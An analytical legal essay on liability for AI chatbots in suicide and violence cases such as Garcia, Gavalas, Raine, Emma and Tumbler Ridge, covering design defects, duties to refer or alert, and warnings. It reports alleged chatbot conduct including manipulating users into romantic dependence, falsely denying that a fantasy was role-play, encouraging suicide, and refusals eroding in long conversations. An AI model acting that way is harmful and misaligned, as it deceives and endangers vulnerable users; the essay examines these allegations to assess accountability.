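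Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. His mother alleges that he spent his last months talking to Character.AI characters that manipulated him and engaged him in sexual role-play. She testified that his companion presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. She says that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him that it was not human or to talk to a person who could help. On his last night he wrote about coming "home" to the character, and it allegedly encouraged him.

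Garcia also alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for children aged 12 and over. She cites an interview in which co-founder Noam Shazeer said the platform was meant to "replace your mom" rather than Google. The remark fits her claim that the product was meant to create emotional attachment, though a jury might have taken it as a joke. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* quotes the company's slogan, "AI that feels alive", and calls human-like design the app's most prominent feature. The organisation advised Garcia's lawyers, so its account is not independent.

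### The allegations in Gavalas, and Google's reply

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old executive in his father's debt-relief business in Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He was going through a divorce, but his father says he had no known mental health problems. According to the complaint, Gemini came to call him its husband and its "king", told him that federal agents were watching him, and sent him on missions to obtain a body for it. In late September, he went armed to a storage site near Miami airport to intercept a truck that never arrived. After the missions failed, Gemini allegedly presented his death as a way for them to be together. He died by suicide on 2 October.

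Lawyers for Gavalas's father say "this was not a malfunction". In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), they allege that Google designed Gemini to "never break character" and to increase engagement through emotional dependency. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* gives the alleged sequence. Gavalas started using Gemini Live, a voice service, on 12 August. The next day Google introduced memory that carried over from earlier conversations, and two days after that he upgraded to a $250-a-month plan with a more capable model. After the upgrade, the chatbot adopted a persona he had not asked for.

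This timing helps show that a change in the product affected his conversations, but not which change. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, blamed the introduction of persistent memory and more sophisticated dialogue, according to *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports the family's claim that the tone shifted after he began using the voice service. An expert could separate the effects of these features by running similar conversations with each one on and off, but would need Google's old software.

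The voice service may be the family's best example of deliberate mirroring. Jargon (2026) reported in *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* that the service's "affective dialog" feature detects emotion in a user's voice and responds to it. Google would find it hard to call this feature an unintended side effect of training. Jargon also reported that Google has acknowledged that people have longer conversations by voice.

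Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Google designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect". It also says that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. According to *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), a Google spokesperson described the conversations as a lengthy fantasy role-play. The complaint disputes this, alleging that when Gavalas asked in August whether they were role-playing, Gemini said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response".

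Transcripts that Jargon reviewed support parts of both accounts. Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in fictional role-play and at times tried to end the conversation, but the scenario resumed. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists a first case management conference for 2 June 2026. Press coverage since then reports no ruling on whether the alleged design was defective.

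### A companion app and a general assistant

People use companion apps for affection and general assistants mostly for practical help, so the defect tests apply to the two differently. Under the consumer-expectations test, a person who signs up for "AI that feels alive" would struggle to argue that its affection was a defect, and would have to object to something else, such as a character that discouraged a child from seeking help. *Gavalas* fits that test better, because few people who open an assistant to plan a trip expect it to call itself their wife.

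The risk-benefit test may also favour the plaintiff when the product is an assistant rather than a companion app. Affection is much of what a companion app sells, and removing it could destroy the product. An assistant can explain a contract or write code without saying that it loves the user. Google could reply that warmth makes an assistant more pleasant to use and that people want help with fiction, but neither purpose requires Gemini to tell a user who asks that their romance is real.

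Companies that sell assistants cannot easily argue that they did not foresee emotional use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent used dedicated companions. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones did more to form a relationship with the user.

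### When the user chose the role

A company can argue that the user wrote the story and the model only played the role it was given. This defence is stronger for an assistant than for a companion app, because a company that invites users to pick a romantic partner cannot call the romance an unforeseeable use. If the user is 14, his choice of role is also little evidence that the role was safe for him.

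The argument is fairer when an adult started the fantasy with an assistant. A company should not be liable just because a dark story became darker at the user's request. The parties in *Gavalas* disagree about who began the role-play. Gavalas's father found about 2,000 printed pages of conversation, which ought to show whether his son asked for the persona.

Even if he did, his father could still claim that the defect lay in how hard it was to leave the role. Gavalas allegedly asked directly whether the events were real and received a false answer. A safer model would answer truthfully and then offer to continue the story. This would sometimes interrupt a novelist for a few seconds when a character asked the same thing, but failing to answer a confused user honestly could do far more harm. The claim would also leave most role-play alone, which makes it easier to defend against the objection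 that the plaintiff wants to ban fiction.

### Experiments on dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest early trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

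People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. The association was strongest for dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, so an unmeasured cause, such as a bad month at home, could have increased both their use and their distress. They also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, far less than the hours a day that some plaintiffs describe.

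The results for voice are awkward for plaintiffs because, among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice reported less dependence than those who used text. Fang and colleagues concluded that a more human-like design does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes. OpenAI will probably cite that conclusion, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The text version was itself warm, with more empathetic replies than either voice. The engaging voice also kept people talking longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If longer use increases dependence, comparing people with equal use leaves out one way the voice could do harm.

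Kirk and colleagues tested warmth more directly by making five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They did this with a steering vector, a numerical pattern added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Each of the 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

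Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised people's distress at parting by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, their feeling of being understood by about 10, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting and fell at the most intense one, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that peak. Over the month, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging, but their distress at parting grew.

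The researchers classed participants as showing signs of dependency if they came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one more person fitted this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and the researchers found no difference between warm and cold versions in emotional or social health after four weeks. The trial therefore supports a claim that design can cause attachment, but it does not show that the attachment caused psychiatric illness or a death.

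Other results suggest that companions are not addictive for everyone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on users' social lives, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But a trial of this size could miss rare harm. If about 90 people used the companion and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be around 3 per cent.

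*Living with AI Companions*, a September 2026 paper, reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. This does not establish that AI companionship is the cause, since people whose friendships are already failing may turn to AI more. Harm may also be concentrated in a small group. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. OpenAI employees co-wrote that study and the one on the trial with MIT, so by spring 2025 the company had evidence that users' attachment was worth monitoring.

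### Benefits that count in the defence

Under the risk-benefit test, a jury should also consider the people a companion helps. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a 2024 study by De Freitas and others in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as contact with another person. Feeling "heard" explained part of the improvement. The paper adds that a companion that is always available may support people with depression or anxiety through difficult periods, so the constant availability that plaintiffs call a defect could be a benefit to some users.

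In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely after four weeks, though they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not rule out a seasonal change. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions raised people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 immediately after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month.

The legally relevant benefit is the one users would lose under the alternative design. If a cooler chatbot relieves loneliness equally well, the company cannot use that relief to justify a warmer one. The British trial's results support the plaintiffs on this point, at least for assistants, because warmth brought no lasting gain in health and people rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful. But the participants were a cross-section of adults, and a company could argue that severely isolated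 people gain more from warmth than the average participant.

### Which safer designs work?

Reminders that the chatbot is an AI are easy to add, and Garcia complained that her son's companion gave none when he needed one. But in *Gavalas*, the reminders that Google relies on did not stop the fantasy. That case shows a weakness in leaving reminders to the model, which can give one and then go back to the role, though it does not show that reminders never work. A notice from the app itself would at least not depend on the role-play. Both kinds of reminder correct a mistaken belief about what the chatbot is, but someone may grow attached to it without holding that belief.

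Limits on romantic role-play for minors are easier to justify, because little benefit is lost and the users are children. Garcia asked Congress to prohibit "romantic or sensual" chatbot replies to them. Character Technologies later went further, barring under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, which suggests that a restriction was feasible. How well a restriction works depends on identifying minors correctly. The large trials recruited adults, so they cannot show how much a limit would reduce dependence among teenagers.

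Memory is easy to turn off by default, but a plaintiff who proposes this as an alternative design would struggle to show that it reduces the risk. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model with access to their earlier conversations and others a model without it. Participants noticed the difference, and those whose model had memory saw the AI as slightly more like a friend, but memory had mostly no effect on attachment or well-being. The plaintiff's best response is that the study's four weeks of short sessions differ from a long crisis. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Chow that guardrails seem to become more fragile as conversations get longer.

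The link between heavy use and dependence is an argument for session breaks. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. But the OpenAI and MIT trial did not test whether forcing people to stop would help them. A forced break could also distress someone using the chatbot to get through a bad night.

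The alternative with the best experimental support is a less relationship-seeking model. It reduced attachment, and people came to like the less relationship-seeking versions more over the month. The researchers changed this trait without retraining the whole model, although their model was much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Companies have made related changes. Lines quotes a reply from October 2025 in which GPT-4o refused to impersonate a divine being, a role it had allegedly played in March. After the *Gavalas* suit, Google announced that it had trained Gemini to avoid "confirming false beliefs", according to the Miami Herald. Both changes make it harder to argue that the behaviour was unavoidable, though neither proves what the company could have done before the injury.

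A company can still object that too much coldness does harm. In the British trial, 16 per cent of people with the coldest version felt worse after saying goodbye to it, compared with 2 to 4 per cent of those with the other versions. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the neutral voice more often failed to offer support, and its heavy users reported more problematic use than heavy users of text. A plaintiff would do better to propose a moderately reserved model that responds kindly to distressed users but does not claim to love them.

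## Must a chatbot stop, refer or alert someone when a user is in danger?

Claims about escalation differ from claims about sycophancy and emotional mirroring because they concern what the chatbot or its maker failed to do once a user was in danger, not what the chatbot wrote. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* argues that any reasonable system would have suggested that Adam Raine seek help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. These are three different duties. A chatbot can refuse a request or end a conversation without telling anyone, and it can refer a user to a crisis line and keep talking. To alert a parent or the police, the company has to disclose a private conversation. Plaintiffs can reasonably argue that a safe design includes refusals and referrals, but they will find it much harder to establish a duty to alert anyone, particularly if only the user is at risk.

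### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at age 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

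OpenAI has software that scores messages for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The number flagged each week allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded his age. Yet OpenAI's systems allegedly never stopped a conversation.

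The complaint alleges that the software recorded these scores in real time, and that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI did not run one. Developers can use the same software on any text, so the family's lawyers may have produced some of the scores after Adam's death. That would matter a good deal to a claim that OpenAI knew about Adam, but little to a design claim, because OpenAI would still have had a tool that could catch such messages. The tool was also unreliable, since it allegedly gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of zero.

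Like Brooks, the Raines point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and song lyrics. The comparison is stronger in their case because a request for a suicide method is easy to recognise. But the comparison supports only a duty to refuse. In one of the complaint's examples, ChatGPT declines to make an image of a public figure but continues the conversation by offering to help with something else.

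The complaint also cites the GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single questions about self-harm instructions but 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. If those figures describe the version Adam used, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse and its refusals failed in ordinary use. A design claim based on that failure is simpler than one that requires the software to judge a user's state of mind.

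### Did OpenAI weaken its rules?

The Raines allege that OpenAI loosened its written rules in two steps. Guidelines from July 2022 listed self-harm among the content that ChatGPT should refuse to produce. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. Under the Spec, the model should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and should not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

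The archived February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) confirms part of this account. It lists reproducing copyrighted work, but not self-harm, under disallowed content, and it instructs the model never to quit the conversation. But a separate rule forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm. In that rule's example, the model refuses a request for methods and gives the number of a crisis line.

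The complaint quotes the prohibition but argues that it contradicted the instruction to keep talking. The Spec largely resolves that conflict. OpenAI gave the prohibition "platform" authority, its highest level, and the instruction only "user" authority, so the prohibition takes precedence when the two conflict. A model could also follow both by refusing to discuss a method and continuing to talk about how the user feels.

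The Raines probably overstate the 2022 rule as well, reading it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The guidelines reproduced in their complaint cover requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and someone who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for such content.

The timing also needs more proof. The complaint links the February revision to a rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. But the Spec says each model should follow the version it was trained on, so the revision did not necessarily change the ChatGPT Adam was using on the day it was published. The family would need training records to show when the model's behaviour changed.

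Even so, a rule against ever quitting can be criticised because it means the model cannot end a conversation even when its safeguards are failing. OpenAI can answer that abandoning a suicidal person may be worse. Anthropic made a similar judgement in August 2025, when it let some Claude models end abusive conversations but told them not to if a user might be at imminent risk. A better alternative design might therefore refuse all discussion of suicide methods, repeat the referral and keep a short, supportive conversation open.

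In October 2025, the Raines' lawyers amended the complaint to allege intent rather than recklessness, calling the removal of the refusal rule "intentional". The formal claims are still strict liability, negligence and related claims, with no intentional tort such as battery, so the allegation matters mainly for punitive damages. For those damages, California defines malice to include both an intent to injure and despicable conduct in conscious disregard of others' safety.

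Companies always rewrite rules on purpose, so the Raines need to show that OpenAI knew the change would endanger users. They allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they expect to prove later. OpenAI could say that it changed the rule because flat refusals leave distressed people without support.

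### The law when the user is in danger

American law imposes no general duty to rescue. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning can usually walk on without liability. The main exceptions apply to someone who created the danger, has a special relationship with the person at risk, or has undertaken to help.

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is the most useful California precedent for OpenAI on referral. Kenneth Nally died by suicide at 24 after receiving counselling from his church's pastors. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. Earlier decisions had imposed a duty to prevent suicide on hospitals, which had patients in their care and some control over them. The court also feared that liability would discourage people from offering counselling.

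OpenAI can argue that if a pastor who knows a troubled man personally has no duty to refer him to help, a chatbot has none either. The Raines can answer that the pastors were accused of doing too little, while ChatGPT allegedly made Adam's situation worse. If a jury believes that, the exception for people who create a danger may apply, and *Nally* would help OpenAI much less. The court's policy concern is also weaker for a company that can add a referral to millions of conversations at almost no cost.

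A duty to alert the family has even less support. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter might take her own life. The court gave weight to the confidentiality of treatment and distinguished a patient's risk to herself from a risk of violence to others. A psychiatrist can still be liable for careless treatment. But it would be odd for a chatbot company to have a broader duty to warn parents than a doctor has.

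Plaintiffs can also claim negligent undertaking. Someone who voluntarily begins to protect another person must use reasonable care, and can be liable if carelessness increases the danger or if people rely on the promised protection. OpenAI's scanning of messages looks like such an undertaking, but Adam's parents did not know about it, so they could not have relied on it. A parent who switches on safety alerts and therefore watches a child less closely would have a better claim. Awkwardly, a company that offers alerts may take on a liability that a company without them avoids.

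### Treating the failure as a design defect

Plaintiffs can avoid part of this law by suing over a defect in the product. If a heater with no automatic cut-off burns someone, a court asks whether the heater was defective, not whether its maker had a duty to rescue the person. Similarly, the Raines can argue that a chatbot that discusses suicide methods after hundreds of warning signs lacks a basic safety feature. Strict liability does not require a special relationship, so *Nally* does not directly resolve that claim.

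The argument fits refusals and referrals, which are functions of the software. It fits a call to the police less well, because an employee normally has to read the conversation and decide whether to call. That decision looks like the company's conduct, so a judge would probably apply the ordinary rules on duty.

Plaintiffs who call an omission a design defect can still lose. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a family hit by a driver who was using FaceTime argued that Apple should have designed the iPhone to block video calls while driving. A California appeals court rejected their negligence claim, and it rejected their strict liability claim because the link between the design and the crash was too remote. The Raines can distinguish that case because ChatGPT, unlike the iPhone, allegedly discussed the harm with its user, talking with Adam about suicide for months.

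*Emma v. Google* is the best test so far of whether a missing alert can be a defect. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that a 13-year-old girl began using Gemini in December 2025 through Google's search page on a school laptop, and that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages with it. They allege that Gemini diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and advised her on hiding her distress. They also allege that Google sent no alert to her school or parents, and withheld from student accounts the full chat records it gives ordinary users.

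Her parents learned of the danger only because separate monitoring software was sending alerts to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. The former counsellor contacted them, and her father intervened in time. This helps the family show that an alert was feasible and could work, but it also shows that an alert can go to the wrong person.

An alert is easier to justify on a school account than on an adult's private one. The provider knows that the user is probably a child, and the school has staff responsible for the child. A mistaken message to a school counsellor also does less damage than a mistaken visit from the police. Google could still argue that supervising pupils was the school's job, since the school had chosen its own monitoring software.

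### The law when the user threatens others

Therapists have a limited duty to protect other people from their patients. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. No one had warned her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A later statute limits the duty to cases where a patient makes a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

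OpenAI denies having this duty in the federal suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old user killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argued it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. If accurate, these numbers are a good answer to a claim that the chatbot never refused or referred her, but a poor answer to a claim that it should have alerted someone, because the software detected a problem each time it refused.

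The plaintiffs' main evidence concerns the actions of people at OpenAI rather than its software. OpenAI banned the shooter's account before the attack, but she opened another (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The company has said it considered alerting the police but did not (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*). British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

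That history makes the danger more foreseeable but does not by itself create a duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. OpenAI has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where a court might approach the question of duty differently.

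The estate in *Joshi* faces a harder version of the same problem. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned. That argument is harder to make about an account its staff had reviewed and banned. Florida law is also less helpful to the estate. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* even for a psychiatrist, although the state has since required psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police. The estate therefore has good reason to emphasise ChatGPT's alleged encouragement and help to the gunman, and OpenAI's decision to leave his account open.

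### Giving a dangerous user his account back

Negligent entrustment, which the estate also pleads in *Joshi*, usually involves supplying a car or a gun. The supplier must have known, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously. Because the wrong is the act of supplying it, the plaintiff does not need to show a duty to rescue. *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) involves the same claim on unusually specific facts.

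The plaintiff's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, allegedly came to believe through ChatGPT that he had cured sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. He also used it to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. On 28 August 2025, OpenAI closed his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal. The next day it restored the account and apologised.

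In November, Doe told OpenAI that he was stalking her with ChatGPT's help and asked it to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she alleges that it never contacted her again. His messages became death threats. In January 2026, the police arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

Her November report is better evidence than the August ban because in it a named victim identified the user and described what he was doing. OpenAI can say that the ban was a false alarm which a reviewer corrected, and a warning about weapons does not obviously predict stalking. To fill this gap, the complaint alleges that the reviewed account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But it later states that Doe saw the title in a screenshot from about 25 September, almost a month after the review.

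Doe does not have the user's chat logs, so her account of what OpenAI could see rests on emails and documents he sent. She must also persuade the court that restoring access to software counts as supplying a dangerous thing. Unlike someone who lends a car, OpenAI could end his access at any moment, which strengthens the case for continuing responsibility.

### How many alerts would be wrong?

The Raines cite OpenAI's documentation for the claim that its software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. That figure doesn't show that the software is good enough for automatic alerts, because accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when the thing it detects is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so a detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85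 per cent of users.

Suppose that a detector correctly flags 99.8 per cent of the users with such signs and correctly ignores 99.8 per cent of the others. With 800 million weekly users, the results for one week would be:

| | Users with signs of suicidal planning | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,197,600 | 1,597,600 |
| Not flagged | 2,400 | 797,202,400 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 798,800,000 |

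The share of flags that are correct is:

(0.998 × 0.0015) / (0.998 × 0.0015 + 0.002 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.43

So 57 per cent of the 2.8 million flags would be wrong, and most of the correct ones would not involve someone about to die. In an interview quoted in the Raine complaint, Sam Altman guessed that about 1,500 people a week died by suicide after probably discussing it with ChatGPT. Even if the detector flagged all of them, they would account for fewer than one flag in 1,800.

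The results are worse if the software judges each message separately. If an ordinary user sends 20 messages a week and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of a false flag, nearly 4 per cent of ordinary users, or 31 million people, would be falsely flagged at least once that week. Requiring three flags in a week would cut that number to about 7,000 if the errors were independent. In practice they are not, because a novelist writing about suicide, or a nurse studying it, could trigger the same mistake many times. The rule would still remove many chance errors, and Adam, who had more than 20 flagged messages a week, would have met it.

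These numbers affect the three duties differently. If the software mistakenly shows someone a crisis hotline, that person loses a few seconds. A mistaken refusal is more annoying, and a mistaken call to the police can be frightening or dangerous. A company could therefore set a low threshold for referrals and a high one for alerts, with trained staff reviewing the most serious cases. The risk of false alarms is a weak defence once a person has reviewed the account, as OpenAI's staff had before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

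### Privacy

People tell chatbots things that they would not tell their families, and some would stop if they expected the company to report what they said. A teenager might have good reason to fear a parent's reaction, and an adult might fear involuntary treatment. In August 2025 OpenAI said that, after human review, it might tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, citing users' privacy.

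That policy resembles the line between *Tarasoff* and *Bellah*, and is reasonable for adults. It is harder to defend for a 13-year-old, because children are less able to seek help themselves and their parents are already legally responsible for their safety.

Federal law may restrict whom a company can tell. The Stored Communications Act limits disclosure of users' messages but allows a provider to give them to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The exception does not require disclosure, and it does not cover a call to a relative. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to chatbots. OpenAI cited the Act as one reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). A company that relies on the Act should also be able to use its emergency exception. A company can reduce the problem by asking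 users in advance whom it may contact.

### California's statute and the new alerts

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, makes some of these duties statutory. Since 1 January 2026, an operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. From July 2027, operators must report their number of referrals each year. The law does not require them to alert a parent or the police.

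Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law came too late for Adam Raine, but Emma's family has included a claim under it. They will have to show that Gemini in a search page is a companion chatbot. The statute defines that partly by the system's ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes systems used only for purposes such as customer service. The family can point to the thousands of messages, though Google can say that AI Mode is a search tool. The statute also preserves other legal duties, so an operator that follows it can still face a negligence or product claim.

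Companies have gone further than the statute by adding alerts. In September 2025, OpenAI let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and said it would notify them if trained reviewers found signs of acute distress. The Raine complaint nonetheless alleges that the new controls do not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm. Its stronger objection is that parents have to find the controls and switch them on. A teenager can also avoid them by opening another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did to get around her ban.

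## What must a company warn users about?

A failure-to-warn claim concerns what a company told people about its chatbot's risks. It differs from a claim that the company should have alerted a parent or the police about a particular user in danger. A warning lets people avoid a risk or keep their children away from it, so plaintiffs do not have to propose a different model. But they must show that a warning would have changed what happened, which many will find difficult.

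### What the plaintiff has to prove

California's leading case is *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician at a naval shipyard, blamed asbestos for his lung disease, and the manufacturers wanted to show that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. The state's Supreme Court allowed that evidence. It held that a company is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if it knew of the risk or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge of the time. When challenging a product's design, however, a California plaintiff can also use knowledge gained after the sale.

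The court also explained how this rule differs from negligence. A company whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings might reasonably decide not to warn, and a jury could find that it was not negligent. The company could still be strictly liable, because the risk was knowable. An AI company would be in that position if its internal tests showed little sycophancy but outside researchers had already found a lot of it.

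The plaintiff has to show that the company could have known of the particular risk. Someone injured by sycophancy in the summer of 2025 can do that fairly easily, since OpenAI had publicly linked the trait to mental health that May. Someone injured in 2024 would have good evidence that chatbots were sycophantic, but much less evidence that sycophancy could worsen a delusion. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard had raised that possibility in 2023, but only as a hypothesis.

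Florida, which in June 2026 became the first state to sue OpenAI, wants warnings about more speculative risks. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT could cause behavioural addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. It cites researchers who found all six recognised components of addiction in teenagers' posts about their chatbot use, and a study that recorded weaker brain activity in people who used a chatbot for a writing task. But teenagers who post about overuse are not typical users, and weaker brain activity during a task is not a lasting decline, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that science had not established either risk.

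A company need not warn about a danger that users already recognise, such as the sharpness of a knife. Most people know that a chatbot can be wrong, but fewer know that its errors tend to favour their own opinions. Participants in one sycophancy experiment tended not to notice this bias.

### Would a warning have changed anything?

In her failure-to-warn claim against Character Technologies, Megan Garcia alleged that if she had known of the app's "inherent dangers", she would have kept her son off it and could have sought other help. Judge Conway let the claim go forward because she held that this allegation, which Rinkerman quotes, was enough to plead that the missing warning caused the injury.

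Almost any bereaved parent could honestly make the same allegation, and Conway had to assume it was true. At trial, the company could have asked whether a ban would have worked, since Sewell Setzer's parents had confiscated his phone and he got around that before his last conversation with the character. Garcia could have answered that a parent who knew the specific danger would have done more than take away a phone. The settlement left that question unresolved.

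Adult users have a harder task, because they must show that they would have read the warning and acted on it. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother gave her baby children's aspirin without reading the English label or asking anyone to translate it, and he suffered brain damage from an illness associated with aspirin. California's Supreme Court found no connection between the label's wording and the injury, because the mother never learned what the label said. An AI company could make the same argument about a user who clicked past its warnings. The user could reply that the company should have put the warning where people would notice it.

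A failure-to-warn claim adds little to the shooting cases. According to Rinkerman, the *Joshi* complaint alleges that OpenAI did not warn the public of several hazards, including false answers that look authoritative and a tendency to help people do harm. But no notice on ChatGPT would have alerted Tiru Chabba to the danger on campus that day, and a warning that ChatGPT might help people do harm would be very unlikely to deter a gunman who wanted that help.

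### A warning about a trait

A useful warning names the tendency, the harm it can do and a way to avoid that harm. For sycophancy, it might read: "This chatbot tends to agree with you, even when you are wrong. Some people have become delusional during long conversations. Check important beliefs with someone you trust." OpenAI would probably object to the second sentence because it suggests that the chatbot caused the delusions, which no court has found. But without that sentence, users would not learn that the danger goes beyond undeserved praise. A warning about emotional mirroring could say that the chatbot may sound as if it cares about the user, and that heavy users sometimes come to depend on it.

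California's SB 243 already requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This warning gives parents very little information, since it doesn't identify those minors or describe any signs to look for.

Who a company should warn depends on who can act on the warning. A 14-year-old may ignore a warning that would alarm his mother, so a company that knows a user is a child has good reason to warn the parents directly. If the child uses a school laptop, as in *Emma v. Google*, the school also needs the information because it decides whether to leave the chatbot switched on.

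The timing of a warning also matters. A warning at sign-up reaches every account holder, but perhaps months before they need it. Users may be more likely to notice a warning during a conversation, at least until they have seen it so often that they stop reading it. A warning during a conversation can also be much more specific. The Florida Attorney General cites a lawsuit by the parents of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a combination of drugs was safe. A reply saying that the combination could kill him would have been a much better warning than a general notice about errors.

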